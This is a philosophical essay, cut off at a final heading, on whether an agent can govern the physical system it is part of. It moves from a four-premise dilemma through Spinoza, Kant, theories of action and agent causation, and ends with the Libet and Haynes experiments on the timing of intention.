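# Can an agent be part of the system it governs?

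## The argument that an agent inside a system is only one of its parts

In philosophy, an agent is a being with the capacity to act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, agents in a very broad sense are almost everywhere, since any two things that affect each other can be said to act on each other. Philosophers usually use "agency" more narrowly to mean the performance of intentional actions, such as switching on a light in order to read. Agents in this sense seem to govern things, beginning with their own bodies. Yet they are made of the same matter as the things they govern, and physical causes act on them as on everything else.

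Suppose a woman in a stuffy room gets up and opens the window. We would say she did it. But the stale air made her uncomfortable, the discomfort made her want fresh air, signals ran down her nerves, her muscles contracted, and her hand turned the latch. Each step caused the next, and it is hard to say where she comes in. If she is one of the steps, then earlier steps moved her just as her hand moved the latch. If she stands behind the steps and directs them, it is unclear how she belongs to the same world as the latch, or how she could act on her nerves. Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, raise the same worry about living things in general: perhaps the organism never causes anything, and only some biochemical pathway or neural activity within it does.

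Call this the dilemma: an agent inside a system is only a component of it, while an agent outside cannot belong to nature.

### Four premises

Written out as an argument, the dilemma needs four premises.

1. An agent that governs a system makes a difference to what the system does.
2. Whatever makes a difference to a system is either a component of it or acts on it from outside.
3. A component does only what its causes make it do, so other things govern it and it does not govern.
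4. Nothing acts on nature from outside.

If all four premises are true, no agent governs anything in nature. Premise 2 concerns systems in general, while premise 4 concerns nature as a whole. Enlarging the system connects them. A driver steers a car without being part of it, but the driver and the car also form a system, and so do the driver, the car, the road and whatever else affects them. Once the system includes the agent and everything that acts on the agent, anything outside it would have to be outside nature.

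Premise 1 is hard to quarrel with. If the window would have opened whatever the woman wanted, she did not govern it.

Premise 2 relies on the idea of a component, a part of a system that has causes and effects within that system. The latch and a nerve cell in the woman's arm are both components. Components and their connections make up a causal network, a set of variables or events with arrows running from cause to effect. A simple one runs from stale air to discomfort, to a wish, to a movement, to an open window. According to premise 2, anything that matters to the network is either part of it or an outside cause acting on it.

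However, an agent can be "elsewhere" in the harmless sense of being outside a description but still inside nature. The physicist Carlo Rovelli gives the example of a gas that heats up when compressed. A person may push the piston, or wind may drive a mass of air down a mountainside. Both the person and the wind count as agents to someone describing the gas, because the description ignores the physical links that lead up to them. Rovelli (2020), in *Agency in Physics*, argues more generally that agency belongs to a way of describing events and does not refer to the events alone. The dilemma needs a stronger sense of "elsewhere", in which the agent escapes physical law altogether. Rovelli calls this a "supernatural agent" and declines to discuss it, since it would contradict what we know of the world.

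Premise 3 contains two claims joined by "so". The first is that a component does only what its causes make it do. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) presents an argument for this claim in order to reject it. According to this argument, my neurons determine what I experience at each moment, and their previous state determines their next state. So my neurons have already determined what I will do, and my experience of deciding adds nothing.

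The first of those steps is a claim of supervenience, a kind of dependence in which nothing changes at the higher level without a change at the lower one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* illustrates the idea with a perfect forger, who copies an El Greco in every microphysical detail. The copy must have the same colours and weight as the original, because these supervene on the physical make-up of the canvas. But El Greco did not paint the copy, so authorship does not supervene on the canvas alone. If a person's wishes supervene on the state of her brain, two people with exactly the same brain state have the same wishes.

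Probabilistic laws of physics would do little to weaken this argument. A component's behavior would then depend partly on chance as well as on its causes, but a component that acts by chance is not governing any more than one that acts by necessity.

The weaker part of premise 3 is the inference from "its causes move it" to "it does not govern". Something can be moved by its causes and still move other things, as a hand does when it turns a latch. The inference therefore needs a further premise, that governing requires starting a causal chain and not merely continuing one. Much of the disagreement about agency is about whether to accept that premise.

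Premise 4 rests on causal closure, the thesis that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. If closure holds, a physiologist who traces the woman's arm movement back through muscle and nerve should never find a gap that only something non-physical could fill. René Descartes believed that an immaterial mind moves the body, and his physics left room for it. According to *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain*, Descartes held that nature conserves the amount of motion, which depends on speed but not direction. A mind could therefore redirect particles in the brain without breaking this law. Leibniz replaced it with the conservation of kinetic energy and the conservation of momentum, which does have a direction. Under Leibniz's laws, the earlier values of all physical quantities determine the later ones, which leaves no room for a mind to redirect particles.

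Even so, closure does not quite establish premise 4. The philosopher David Papineau's version, "All physical effects have sufficient physical causes", does not rule out an effect having a non-physical cause as well. *Causal closure principles and emergentism* uses this gap to defend the possibility of an emergentist dualism, on which minds arise within nature without being physical. It argues that this view is consistent with the strongest closure principles anyone can plausibly advocate.

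### Spinoza and Kant

The dilemma is much older than neuroscience. In the seventeenth century, Baruch Spinoza complained in *Ethics Part 3, On the Origin and Nature of the Emotions* that most writers on human conduct treat man as "a kingdom within a kingdom". They suppose that people disturb the order of nature instead of following it, and have absolute control over their actions. Spinoza proposed to study human actions and desires as if they were lines, planes and solids. Elsewhere in *The Ethics* he explains that people make this mistake so easily because they are conscious of their actions but unaware of the causes. A drunken man, for example, believes he is freely choosing to say things that he would rather have kept to himself once he is sober.

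Spinoza holds that a part of nature can act, provided that its own nature explains what happens. He defines acting in terms of an adequate cause, one through which its effect can be clearly understood. We act when something follows from our nature and can be understood through our nature alone, and we are passive when we are only a partial cause. Spinoza denies that any agent stands outside nature but accepts a kind of agent inside it, which amounts to rejecting the inference marked by "so" in premise 3.

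A century later, Immanuel Kant set the two halves of the dilemma against each other in the third antinomy of his *Critique of Pure Reason*, a pair of arguments that each try to refute the other's conclusion. The thesis is that some causes act freely, in addition to those that act by natural law. Kant argues that if every event followed from an earlier one by natural law, the series of causes would never be complete, yet natural law requires a sufficient cause for whatever happens, so something must be able to begin a series by itself. The antithesis is that there is no freedom and everything happens by laws of nature. The argument for it is that a cause that began a series by itself would pass from not acting to acting, and nothing in its previous state would explain the change. Such breaks would destroy the lawful connection of events on which coherent experience depends.

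Kant illustrates the thesis with a person who rises from a chair in complete freedom. The act follows earlier events in time but does not arise out of them. The defender of the antithesis replies, in terms very close to the modern dilemma, that even if such a power existed, it would have to lie "outside the world", and one may never ascribe it to substances within the world.

Kant's proposed solution is to consider the same person from two standpoints. As an appearance, a thing we meet in space and time, the person has an empirical character, and every action follows from earlier events by natural law. As a thing in itself, the person has an intelligible character, which is outside time and which no earlier event determines. Rising from the chair is fully caused when considered from the first standpoint, but can be free when considered from the second. Kant therefore grants premise 3 for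 everything we can experience and denies premise 4 for something we cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Critique of Metaphysics* describes this as giving each side its due while limiting the domain over which its claims hold. According to Allison's *The Third Antinomy* (2012), Kant's aim is to leave conceptual room for a freedom that is incompatible with determinism.

In the preface to the second edition, of 1787, Kant claims only that we can think of the will as free without contradiction, and he denies that we can know it to be free. Since the intelligible character is outside time, no action begins or ends in it, and it cannot hesitate or grow tired. Everything in the woman's action that happens at a particular time belongs to the character that natural causes determine completely. Some later philosophers kept the two standpoints and held that agency makes sense only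 from the practical standpoint of someone deciding what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a common complaint that this view does not answer the original question of how agents can control their actions in a world where event causation explains every movement.

### Where the main positions part ways

Someone who finds all four premises convincing has to accept the error view, which holds that people are wrong to believe they govern what they do. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) summarises the sceptics' position that what we take for a free choice is no more under our control than a reflex, because everything results from a physical system evolving under the laws of nature. List thinks we would lose a great deal by accepting this. Courts, historians and economists all explain what people do by their aims and choices. Without agents, they would have to explain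 a breach of contract the way physicists explain the diffusion of heat. That is a good reason to examine the premises closely, though a sceptic can answer that a useful way of talking may still be false.

The pattern view rejects premise 2. On this view the agent is the organisation of the components, so looking for it among them is like looking for an orchestra among its violins. A pattern here is a regularity in the components that makes it possible to describe them more briefly, or predict them with less computation, than by listing them. The idea is attractive for organisms because, as Potter and Mitchell observe, an organism keeps replacing its atoms while a pattern of processes that maintain one another persists. *A Matter of Time* (2026) requires more than stability. Other processes in the same system must produce and maintain every component that has a causal role there. This requirement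 is meant to distinguish a system whose own organisation generates its norms from one whose apparent goal comes from an observer or a designer. It remains open whether a pattern governs anything, or whether the components do all the governing and the pattern only describes them well.

Defenders of the level view answer that the agent has its own causes at a higher level. A level is a way of describing a system, with its own variables and regularities. One can describe the woman by the states of her neurons, or by her beliefs and desires. Levels may belong only to our descriptions or to the world as well, and *Levels* (List 2019) offers a definition meant to cover both readings.

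Levels are appealing because what holds at one need not hold at another. *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics* (2015) uses them to explain how a person could have done otherwise even if physics is deterministic. For a simple example, suppose that two brain states, differing in a few neurons, both count as "wondering whether to get up". Under the laws of physics, the first leads to getting up and the second to staying put. Each physical state has exactly one successor, but the state of wondering has two possible successors, so the future is open at the level of beliefs and desires.

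A critic will say that this openness is only ignorance of which brain state the woman was in. List would reply that free will belongs to the level at which we describe agents, not the physical level, because it requires an agent with intentions, alternatives to choose from, and control, in the sense that the intentions make the difference to the action. So premise 3 may be true of neurons without being true of the woman.

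*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) goes further and describes the agent as having its own laws at the coarse-grained level. Any such view has to answer the objection that a higher-level cause adds nothing if the physical causes are already sufficient.

Compatibilists, who think that agency or free will can exist in a deterministic world, and theorists who explain agency as control both attack premise 3 without needing a second level. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) use the concept of control to explain why determinism would not undermine agency. They treat agency as a matter of degree, which depends on how much hierarchical structure an agent has inside it. List notes that a judge distinguishes a premeditated crime from harm done by a sleepwalker without asking whether the criminal broke the laws of nature or controlled the formation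 of his own character. Both acts are fully caused, so if the judge's distinction is real, it cannot consist in the absence of causes, and a component might govern because of how causes work through it. The sceptic's best reply is to insist that governing means being the ultimate source, but very little of what people ordinarily call control would meet that standard.

The remaining group agrees that an agent must be a source and believes that people are sources. They usually distinguish event causation from agent causation. In event causation, one event causes another, as when the woman's intention causes her arm to move. In agent causation, the woman herself, rather than any event in her, causes her arm to move. A believer in an immaterial soul can locate this power outside nature and deny premise 4. Most contemporary defenders prefer to deny premise 3. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia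 of Philosophy, they maintain that agent causation is compatible with naturalism and that it is a mistake to assume nature consists only of causal relations between events. Potter and Mitchell try to make this view acceptable in biology by listing eight criteria for an organism to be a cause as a whole. One criterion is low-level indeterminacy, so that the components do not determine everything in advance.

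Event causation remains much more popular than agent causation. If a woman herself, rather than any event, causes her arm to move, it seems mysterious why it moved just when it did, since she had been sitting there all along. Her intention formed at a particular moment, so it could explain the timing. The standard objection to event causation is that if events do all the causing, the agent disappears from the account.

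## Reaching for a cup: the agent and the events inside the agent

A man reaches for a cup of coffee and closes his fingers round it. Himmelreich, in *The Disappearing Agent as an Exclusion Problem*, uses a case like this to set out three candidates for what caused the cup to be in his hand: the man himself; something in his mind, such as his wanting the cup or his intention to take it; and a physiological process, in which neurons fired in his motor cortex, signals ran down his arm, and his fingers closed. Each answer sounds right in some setting. His wife would say that he took the cup, while his neurologist might talk about the motor cortex.

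The answers compete only if one cause rules out another. In 1970, Alvin Goldman asked how a man can cause his acts if his wants and beliefs cause them, and replied that both can be causes. Many others have assumed that they cannot, and Himmelreich argues that the same assumption drives a better-known argument against mental causation. Most of the debate has been about the first two candidates, the man and his intention, and it starts from a theory in which the intention and related mental states do all the causing.

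### Davidson's causal theory

Around 1960 many philosophers denied that reasons cause anything. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they thought that even the sentence "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not cite the decision as a cause of the kneeling. Donald Davidson did more than anyone to overturn this consensus, with his 1963 article "Actions, Reasons, and Causes".

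According to Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, what Davidson called a primary reason always consists of a favourable attitude and a suitable belief. The man wants coffee, and he believes that taking the cup is a way to get some. Davidson argued that a primary reason is a cause of the action. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* gives the main consideration for this view, that we often have several reasons for what we do but only one of them is the reason we did it. Suppose the man also wanted to move the cup before it left a ring on the table. That would have justified taking it too. If he in fact took it for the coffee, something has to make this true. Davidson proposed that the wish for coffee caused the movement and the worry about the table did not. Anyone who denies that reasons are causes needs another account of what makes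 it true.

The theory that grew out of the article is now the standard one. In this theory, an action is a bodily movement that the agent's beliefs and desires cause and also justify in the agent's eyes. The theory suits anyone who wants agents to belong to nature, because it refers only to ordinary events and states, all of which are components in the terms of the dilemma.

Davidson himself identified the problem that the theory has faced ever since. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. The thought so unnerves him that his hands shake and the rope slips. His desire and belief have caused the movement they would have justified, yet he did not drop the other man intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Adding an intention to the list of causes does not help,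 because the climber might form the intention to let go and be so frightened by it that his grip loosens. The deviation does not have to involve emotion either. In another standard example, a neuroscientist detects that someone is trying to raise his arm and makes the arm go up by remote control.

So the theory has to require that mental states cause the movement in the right way, and Davidson despaired of saying what the right way is. Others have made proposals, but Brent (2017), in *Agent causation as a solution to the problem of action*, reports that none has won general acceptance. Defining the right kind of causal chain as one the person controls would be circular, because the theory was meant to explain the person's control.

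### Happenings without an agent

Some critics see deviant chains as a symptom of a worse problem. Abraham Melden complained in *Free Action* (1961) that desires, treated as causes, can explain only "further happenings, not actions performed by agents". The man at the breakfast table would be a place where a wish occurs and then an arm moves. Melden also argued that we must be able to describe a cause without mentioning its effect, but cannot describe a desire without mentioning what it is a desire for. Davidson answered this second argument well. Causation holds between events however we describe them, and "the cause of the fire caused the fire" is true even though the description of the cause mentions the effect. The complaint about happenings is harder to dismiss. Richard Taylor put it in 1966 as a point about identity. When I act, I make something happen, and I am not identical to any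 intention, state or process in me that philosophers propose as the real cause.

Thomas Nagel raises a similar problem by a different argument in chapter 7 of *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He asks us to look at ourselves from outside, as parts of a world in which earlier events cause later ones, or in which some events have no cause at all. Seen this way, whatever we do is "part of a larger course of events that no one 'does'". The feeling that nobody is acting remains whether or not the events are determined. Nagel cannot give up either the inside view or the outside one. He does not conclude that there are no agents, but he admits that he has no solution.

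In *Agency and Actions*, Jennifer Hornsby (2004) turns this unease into an objection to the standard theory. She argues that the theory "leaves agents out" even though statements of it include the word "agent". Her best evidence is a passage in which David Hume observes that when we move a limb, the will does not act on the limb directly. It acts on muscles and nerves, and perhaps on something smaller still. He infers that we have no power to move our limbs, only a power to set these tiny things in motion. By this reasoning, the man cannot take his cup. He can at most set off something in his head that he may never have heard of. Hornsby thinks this conclusion is obviously false, and that Hume reached it because his account contained a chain of events but no being who could move.

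In a companion paper, *Agency and Alienation*, Hornsby argues that knowing more anatomy would not have helped him. She imagines Jane, who learns the whole electrochemical story of an arm movement but never hears of the organism in which it takes place. Jane can understand how an arm comes to go up but may still be puzzled about what it is for someone to raise one. A reductionist will reply that Jane only needs to be told which organism the events belong to and how they are organised. That may be right, but the reductionist then has to describe that organisation, and a list of beliefs and desires does not describe it.

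Hornsby also points to cases in which the agent doesn't move. A woman decides that she shouldn't have a chocolate and keeps her hand where it is. Somebody who wants peace and quiet lets the telephone ring. Both do something intentionally, and their beliefs and desires explain it in the ordinary way, but there is no bodily movement for them to cause. These cases count against defining actions as movements, but they count less against the idea that mental states are causes, since an intention might keep the hand still.

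The natural response to the charge of leaving the agent out is to add more to the account. Michael Bratman, for instance, adds policies about which of one's desires to treat as reasons when deliberating. Brent explains why this looks hopeless. If events do all the causing, the man causes his arm to move only if he is identical with the events that cause it. But he is not identical with his wish for coffee, because he existed an hour ago and the wish did not. The same is true of an intention, a plan or a policy, so if four events in a row leave him with nothing to do, adding a fifth will not give him a role.

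But Brent overlooks that we often cause things through parts of ourselves. A boxer who breaks a man's jaw with his fist is not identical to his fist, but he still broke the jaw. The critics can fairly ask why any event in the mind should be related to the person as the fist is to the boxer, since the climber's fear plainly isn't.

### Velleman's motive

David Velleman took on that question in his 1992 article "What Happens When Someone Acts?". He agreed that in the standard theory the person is "merely the arena" for psychological and physiological events. But he wanted to keep the view that all causation here is causation by events. He compared his task to the mind–body problem. The philosopher of action has to find "an agent at work amid the workings of the mind", much as the philosopher of mind has to find a mind at work in the body.

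Velleman begins with actions in which the person seems only half involved. An addict injects heroin while wishing he could stop. A man meets an old friend, finds himself saying wounding things, and realises afterwards that an unacknowledged resentment had shaped what he said. "It was my resentment speaking," he might say, "not I." Belief and desire cause the behaviour in both cases, so the standard theory applies to both. Velleman argues that the theory misses whatever is present in full-blooded action and absent in these cases.

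In full-blooded action, the agent's role is to form an intention in light of his reasons and then move his limbs to carry it out. The reasons influence him but do not produce the intention by themselves. When his motives conflict, he considers which gives the better reason to act and adds his own force to that one. If some mental state plays exactly this role, then the person plays it by having that state, much as he digests his breakfast by having a stomach that digests it.

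Harry Frankfurt suggested that this state is a desire about one's desires. The willing addict wants his craving to move him, and the unwilling addict wants it not to. Gary Watson objected that a person can disown such a desire as easily as any other, and he looked to the person's values instead. Velleman replies that we can be alienated from our values too. Somebody with a strict upbringing may still feel that resting is wrong, yet regard the feeling as a leftover from childhood. In *Velleman's self-referential theory of action*, Speaks (2004) draws the general lesson that the state cannot be one we review in practical thought, because the agent always conducts the review.

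That leaves whatever drives the review, which Velleman identifies as a desire to act in accordance with reasons. He also describes it as a desire to do what makes sense to oneself. Suppose the coffee drinker's doctor has told him to cut down. He is thirsty but also cautious, and on reflection he judges that one cup will do no harm. The desire to act in accordance with reasons then adds its force to the thirst, and he reaches for the cup. For Velleman this desire is functionally identical to the agent, meaning that it plays the role we attribute to the man himself when we say he decides. His later collection of essays, *The Possibility of Practical Reason* (Velleman, 2014), develops the idea that action as such has a built-in aim.

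Hornsby replies that a state of this kind can't be the agent, because human beings act and a desire is only something they have. Nor is it needed to involve them, because the addict's craving and the friend's resentment were already theirs, however little they liked them. She also finds it strange that the standard theory should work for people who are depressed or addicted but fail when they recover. Velleman can at least answer the first objection. When physiologists say that the stomach digests, we don't accuse them of leaving out the person who ate. But this answer works only if acting is a function in the way that digesting is, which Hornsby denies.

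Alienation is the more awkward test for Velleman, since he used it himself against Frankfurt and Watson. Suppose the coffee drinker is sick of weighing everything up and wishes he could just grab the cup. He seems to have disowned the desire to act on reasons. Velleman would say that if the man rejects the desire for a reason, he relies on it in rejecting it, and that if he really suppresses it, he stops deliberating and ceases to be an agent in the full sense. This reply shows that an agent cannot get rid of the desire. But a prisoner cannot get rid of his cell either, so being unable to get rid of the desire does not make it part of who he is.

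Speaks notices a further problem, that Velleman seems to conflate two desires. One is the desire to act for some reason or other, which a person could hardly lose without ceasing to be an agent, but which doesn't favour any motive over another. The other is the desire to act for the best reason, which could favour one motive, but plenty of people lack it and remain agents. Even this second desire can't break a tie. Pereboom, in *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection*, illustrates this with Ralph, a character of Mark Balaguer's, who could stay in Mayberry and marry Robbi Anna, or move to New York and try to play for the Giants. His reasons are perfectly balanced, and he just picks New York. A desire to do what the reasons favour cannot explain this choice, though choosing certainly looks like something Ralph did.

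### Two ways of leaving the mind's workings alone

Hornsby advises us to stop looking for the agent in the mind. She starts from what we ordinarily mean when we say that people cause things. In one of her examples, a tea drinker puts her cup on the table. The woman causes the result of her action, which is that the cup is on the table. She does not cause the action itself, which is just her putting it there. Taylor had argued that if I cause something, no event distinct from me can be its real cause. With this distinction, Hornsby can say that the woman and an event, her putting the cup there, both cause the cup to be on the table. The two do not compete as causes, because nobody can pick out that event without already having in view a person who is doing something.

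She thinks the standard theory goes wrong when it equates the action with the movement of the arm. The woman's action is her moving her arm, and the arm's movement is something she produces. When philosophers substitute the movement for the action, they leave out both the action and the agent, and adding earlier mental causes will not bring either back.

On Hornsby's account, a person who raises their arm intentionally tries to raise it, and the arm rises because they try. In trying, they exercise their capacity to raise it at will. The intervening neuroscientist poses no problem for this account, because he pre-empts the exercise of that capacity. Paralysis destroys the capacity. In anarchic hand syndrome, a rare result of brain injury, the hand moves against the patient's will, and the patient is not exercising the capacity. Hornsby admits that the account is circular, because it explains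 raising an arm by a capacity to raise it. She accepts this because she was not trying to reduce agency to anything else.

This is a real alternative to both halves of the dilemma. The woman is part of nature, but she is not one of the events in a causal network. However, the the view leaves the relation between her capacity and her neurons unexplained. Hornsby says that the naturalist's chains of events don't contain the causal facts about people. But the woman and her muscles move the same cup, and we would still like to know how the two accounts of its movement fit together.

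Wallace, in *Agency: Let's Mind What's Fundamental*, tries to supply the missing relation while keeping the reduction. He thinks theorists like Velleman explained what the exercise of agency consists in but said little about how the agent herself comes to have it. Calling a desire the agent's proxy only rewords sentences about agents, without establishing whether the agent depends on the proxy or the proxy on the agent. Supervenience does not establish this either, since it is only a correlation and leaves open why the correlation holds.

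Wallace appeals instead to grounding, a relation in which one thing exists or is the case in virtue of another. A ballet, for example, exists in virtue of what the dancers do, but it is neither identical to their movements nor something extra that happens alongside them. He proposes that agents depend on mental events in a similar way, and so refuses to choose between saying that the agent is a set of mental events and that she contributes something beyond them.

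Wallace uses a statue and the clay it is made of to explain why some mental causes yield actions and others do not. If you squash the statue, you still have the clay, because many more arrangements of the material count as a lump of clay than as this statue. Likewise, many arrangements of mental events are enough to produce behaviour, but far fewer are enough to make a person the agent of it. To be the agent, she needs the process behind the movement to overlap with the rest of her psychology, so that her other attitudes could affect it. The climber does not count as having dropped the rope intentionally because fear overrides nearly everything else he cares about. Wallace's other example is a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder who has to check the leftmost knob on the gas stove. He checks because he cares about his family's safety, and sometimes he even approves of checking, but he would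 check whether he approved or not.

The stove case shows that what matters is how the causes of a movement are connected, and one could accept this without holding any view about grounding. The treatment of fear needs more work, because a hiker who runs from a bear is driven by fear and still runs intentionally. Wallace also relies on the claim that things inherit causal powers from whatever constitutes them. Believers in agent causation will answer that they do not mean an inherited power.

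### Causation by the person

Roderick Chisholm gave the modern version of their view in a 1964 lecture. He borrowed Aristotle's example of a man who moves his hand, which moves a staff, which moves a stone. The staff's movement causes the stone's movement, and this is event causation. Chisholm thought that if we follow the chain back far enough, we reach an event in the man's brain that the man caused and no other event did. On this view, each of us is a prime mover unmoved when we act, and the coffee drinker reaching for the cup starts a chain of causes instead of passing one on.

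In Timothy O'Connor's version, the man causes himself to have an intention, and his causing it is his decision, so the decision is not a further event that he has to bring about. Helen Steward, in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), extends the idea to many animals. In her view, an animal settles how its body will move at the moment it acts, which it could not do if the past had already settled the matter. Brent, who has no interest in free will, identifies the agent's contribution with physical effort. When someone lifts a heavy object, the person, not a belief or a desire, exerts the effort to get it off the ground, keep it moving and control its speed. Other writers have looked for agent causation in organisms generally.

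The worry about timing goes back to a 1934 lecture by C. D. Broad. The coffee drinker has been at the table since eight o'clock, so why does he reach for the cup at a quarter past? Answering that he had just smelled the coffee would explain the timing. But smelling the coffee is an event, and that event, rather than the drinker, now seems to cause the reach.

Defenders can point out that we don't reason this way about other things. Water dissolves sugar even though the water was in the glass before anyone dropped the sugar in. The dropping explains when the sugar dissolved, but the water still dissolved it. Similarly, the smell of coffee might give the man an occasion to use his own power. O'Connor holds that reasons shape this power by making some choices more likely than others, but the agent exercises it.

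Broad's sympathisers will say that the sugar's contact with the water leaves nothing about the timing open, whereas the smell of coffee leaves open whether the man reaches now, in a minute or never. They are right, but the timing of any undetermined event is open in this way. A radioactive atom can last for centuries and then decay on a Tuesday, and nothing explains why it decayed that day. Citing a desire that has lasted an hour explains why the man moved at a quarter past no better than citing the man himself. So Broad's objection does not refute agent causation, but defenders of the view still need to say what the agent adds to the dated events and chance.

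Clarke, in *Free Will, Agent Causation, and "Disappearing Agents"*, identifies a problem with the comparison to water. Nearly everyone agrees that people cause things, just as solvents and wrecking balls do. The dispute is over whether such causation is fundamental. Reductionists hold that a substance causes an event if and only if another event involving that substance causes it. If they are wrong and substances are fundamental causes everywhere, one could argue from a disappearing solvent just as well as from a disappearing agent, and human action provides no special evidence. If events do the causing everywhere except in action, the defender of agent causation has to justify a remarkable exception.

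Pereboom adds an objection from physics. If the laws of nature are deterministic, a choice that nothing determines would produce brain changes that depart from those laws, unless free choices always happened to match them. The problem largely remains if the laws are probabilistic. In a large class of possible actions whose physical components each have a probability of about 0.32, we should expect about 32 per cent of those components to occur. If undetermined agents settle whether each component occurs, it would be a wild coincidence for their choices to match that figure every time.

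However, this counts only against agents whose causing falls outside the laws. Ned Markosian and Dana Nelkin defend a kind of agent causation that is compatible with determinism. On their view, the man, as a substance, causes his arm to move, and earlier causes determine that he does so. Such an agent is not what Chisholm called an unmoved mover, and has to govern despite being moved. If an agent can do that, the inference in the third premise of the dilemma fails even for agent causation.

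### Who settles a tie?

Pereboom has a different argument of the same name, directed at event-causal libertarianism, the view that some of our decisions are free because earlier events cause them without determining them. Ralph's choice between Mayberry and New York is the kind of decision libertarians have in mind. For Pereboom, to settle such a choice is to determine which option occurs and to make the difference to it. Ralph's reasons make each outcome equally probable, so they do not settle which one occurs. Since the theory allows no causes except events, nothing else settles it. Ralph therefore does not settle it, and he lacks the control he would need to deserve blame or praise.

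Melden and Hornsby objected that nobody in the standard theory does anything. Pereboom's objection is narrower and concerns only the moment of choice. He grants that Ralph decides, but denies that Ralph has enough control over which way he decides. Ralph's evenly balanced reasons make the problem easier to see, but Pereboom thinks it arises for any choice that earlier events leave open. It would therefore also apply to a man who has every reason to reach for his coffee, as long as nothing determined that he would.

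Clarke replies that nothing before the decision settles whether Ralph will choose New York, as any libertarian would expect, but that Ralph settles it by making the decision and needs to do nothing more. Pereboom could respond that an agent settles something only through fundamental agent causation. If that is a definition, it assumes what he set out to prove, and if it is a substantive claim, it needs an argument.

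Pereboom answers that settling is an exercise of causal control, and that a decision does not cause its own occurrence. Clarke may have shown only that the question has an answer once Ralph has decided, not that Ralph controlled what the answer would be. This objection has some force. In a thought experiment of Peter van Inwagen's, God returns the universe to just before the decision and lets it run again a hundred times. Ralph would go to New York in about fifty of the replays. Balaguer says that Ralph chooses every time, and that in a tie nobody could want more control than that.

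Agent causation would not obviously help. If Ralph, as a substance, causes his decision to move, and a Ralph with exactly the same history causes a decision to stay, the difference between them still looks like luck, as Clarke observes. Pereboom thinks an agent-causal theory can answer this worry, because control lies in the causing itself. But he doubts that we have such a power, because of the laws of physics, and so he is sceptical about free will. He also thinks the argument from ties is weaker against event-causal theories of action in general. A determinist can say that real ties hardly ever occur, and that when one does, something in Ralph settles it as a throw of the dice would.

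## A timed finger movement: is the agent an error?

The philosophers who argue about the coffee cup mostly assume that the man's intention comes early enough to move his hand. In the early 1980s the physiologist Benjamin Libet measured when such intentions occur, and many readers concluded that they come too late. If so, neither the man nor his intention moves the hand, and our belief in agents is a mistake about what happens in brains.

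In 1965, Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered that a slow negative shift in voltage builds up over the scalp for a second or more before people move of their own accord. They called it the readiness potential and took it as a sign that the brain was preparing the movement. Starting from this finding, Libet wanted to know whether the wish to move appears equally early.

### Libet's clock

Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, recruited six college students, but much of one student's data was unusable because her signal was too weak. Each student lay back in a lounge chair and watched a spot of light circle a small screen every 2.56 seconds, with numbers round the edge like those on a clock. The students waited for one full revolution, then quickly bent the fingers or wrist of their right hand when they felt like it. In most sessions, the researchers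 also told them "to let the urge to act appear on its own", without planning when to move.

Afterwards the student reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Scalp electrodes recorded the readiness potential, and forearm electrodes recorded when the muscle became active. The potential is very faint, so a computer averaged it over 40 movements at a time.

The researchers relied most on 20 series in which the students reported no planning before any of the 40 movements. On average, the potential began 535 milliseconds before the muscle became active and the wish came 192 milliseconds before, so the potential began 343 milliseconds before the wish. When students had planned some of their movements, it began about 800 milliseconds before the wish. In five other spontaneous series, the main rise in the potential came late, only 87 milliseconds before the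 wish.

People may be bad at matching a private event to the position of a moving spot. To check this, Libet and colleagues gave the students faint pulses on the hand at random times. The students dated the pulses 47 milliseconds too early on average, and correcting the reported time of the wish by the same amount widens the gap. Less reassuringly, they also reported moving 86 milliseconds before the muscle became active. *Decoding time from space* (2026) says Libet himself believed that people experience a touch about half a second late and unknowingly backdate it, which makes it harder to rely on their dating of wishes. Still, errors of the size he measured would not close a gap of a third of a second.

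Libet concluded that the brain begins a spontaneous voluntary act unconsciously, but he did not rule out conscious control. The wish to move came 150 to 200 milliseconds before the movement, which would leave time for a conscious veto, and the students reported suppressing some urges. *Free will beyond confusion* (2026) gives an everyday example: someone may feel like pouring juice over another person's sweater and not do it. Libet's team also left open the possibility that an act begins consciously when a person deliberates first.

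### Predicting left or right

A third of a second is short enough to leave doubts about the clock, so Chun Siong Soon, Marcel Brass, Hans-Jochen Heinze and John-Dylan Haynes used a brain scanner to look for earlier signs in a 2008 study. Soon (2017) gives a full account in *The Unconscious Formation of Motor and Abstract Intentions*. Participants watched a stream of letters that changed every half second and pressed a left or right button when they felt the urge. They then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. In nearly nine out of ten trials, they had decided within a second of pressing.

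For each person, the researchers trained a program on nine runs of the task to predict from local patterns of brain activity which button the person would press, then tested it on the tenth. Across the 12 people they analysed, patterns at the very front of the brain and in a region further back predicted the choice up to 7 seconds before the person was aware of making it, which is too long a lead to be explained by an error in reading a letter off a screen. The scanner measures blood flow, which lags behind the activity of neurons, so the true lead may be as long as 10 seconds.

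However, the program was right only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The signal might be a decision that the scanner reads badly, or a slight leaning that the person can still go against. In a 2008 press release on the German science news service idw, Haynes and his colleagues said they did not know where the brain makes the final decision, or whether a person can still reverse what these regions have prepared.

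The two buttons matter for the argument about Ralph, who could not choose between Mayberry and New York. Libet's students had only one movement to make, so a libertarian could say that the readiness potential helps cause someone to decide but does not help determine which option they pick. *Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism* (2019) defends this reply but grants that Haynes's experiments look ideally suited to block it, because the signal they measure predicts which option someone picks. But that signal only shifts the odds from 50 to 60 per cent, so much of the choice is left for something else to determine.

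### A stop that somebody else made

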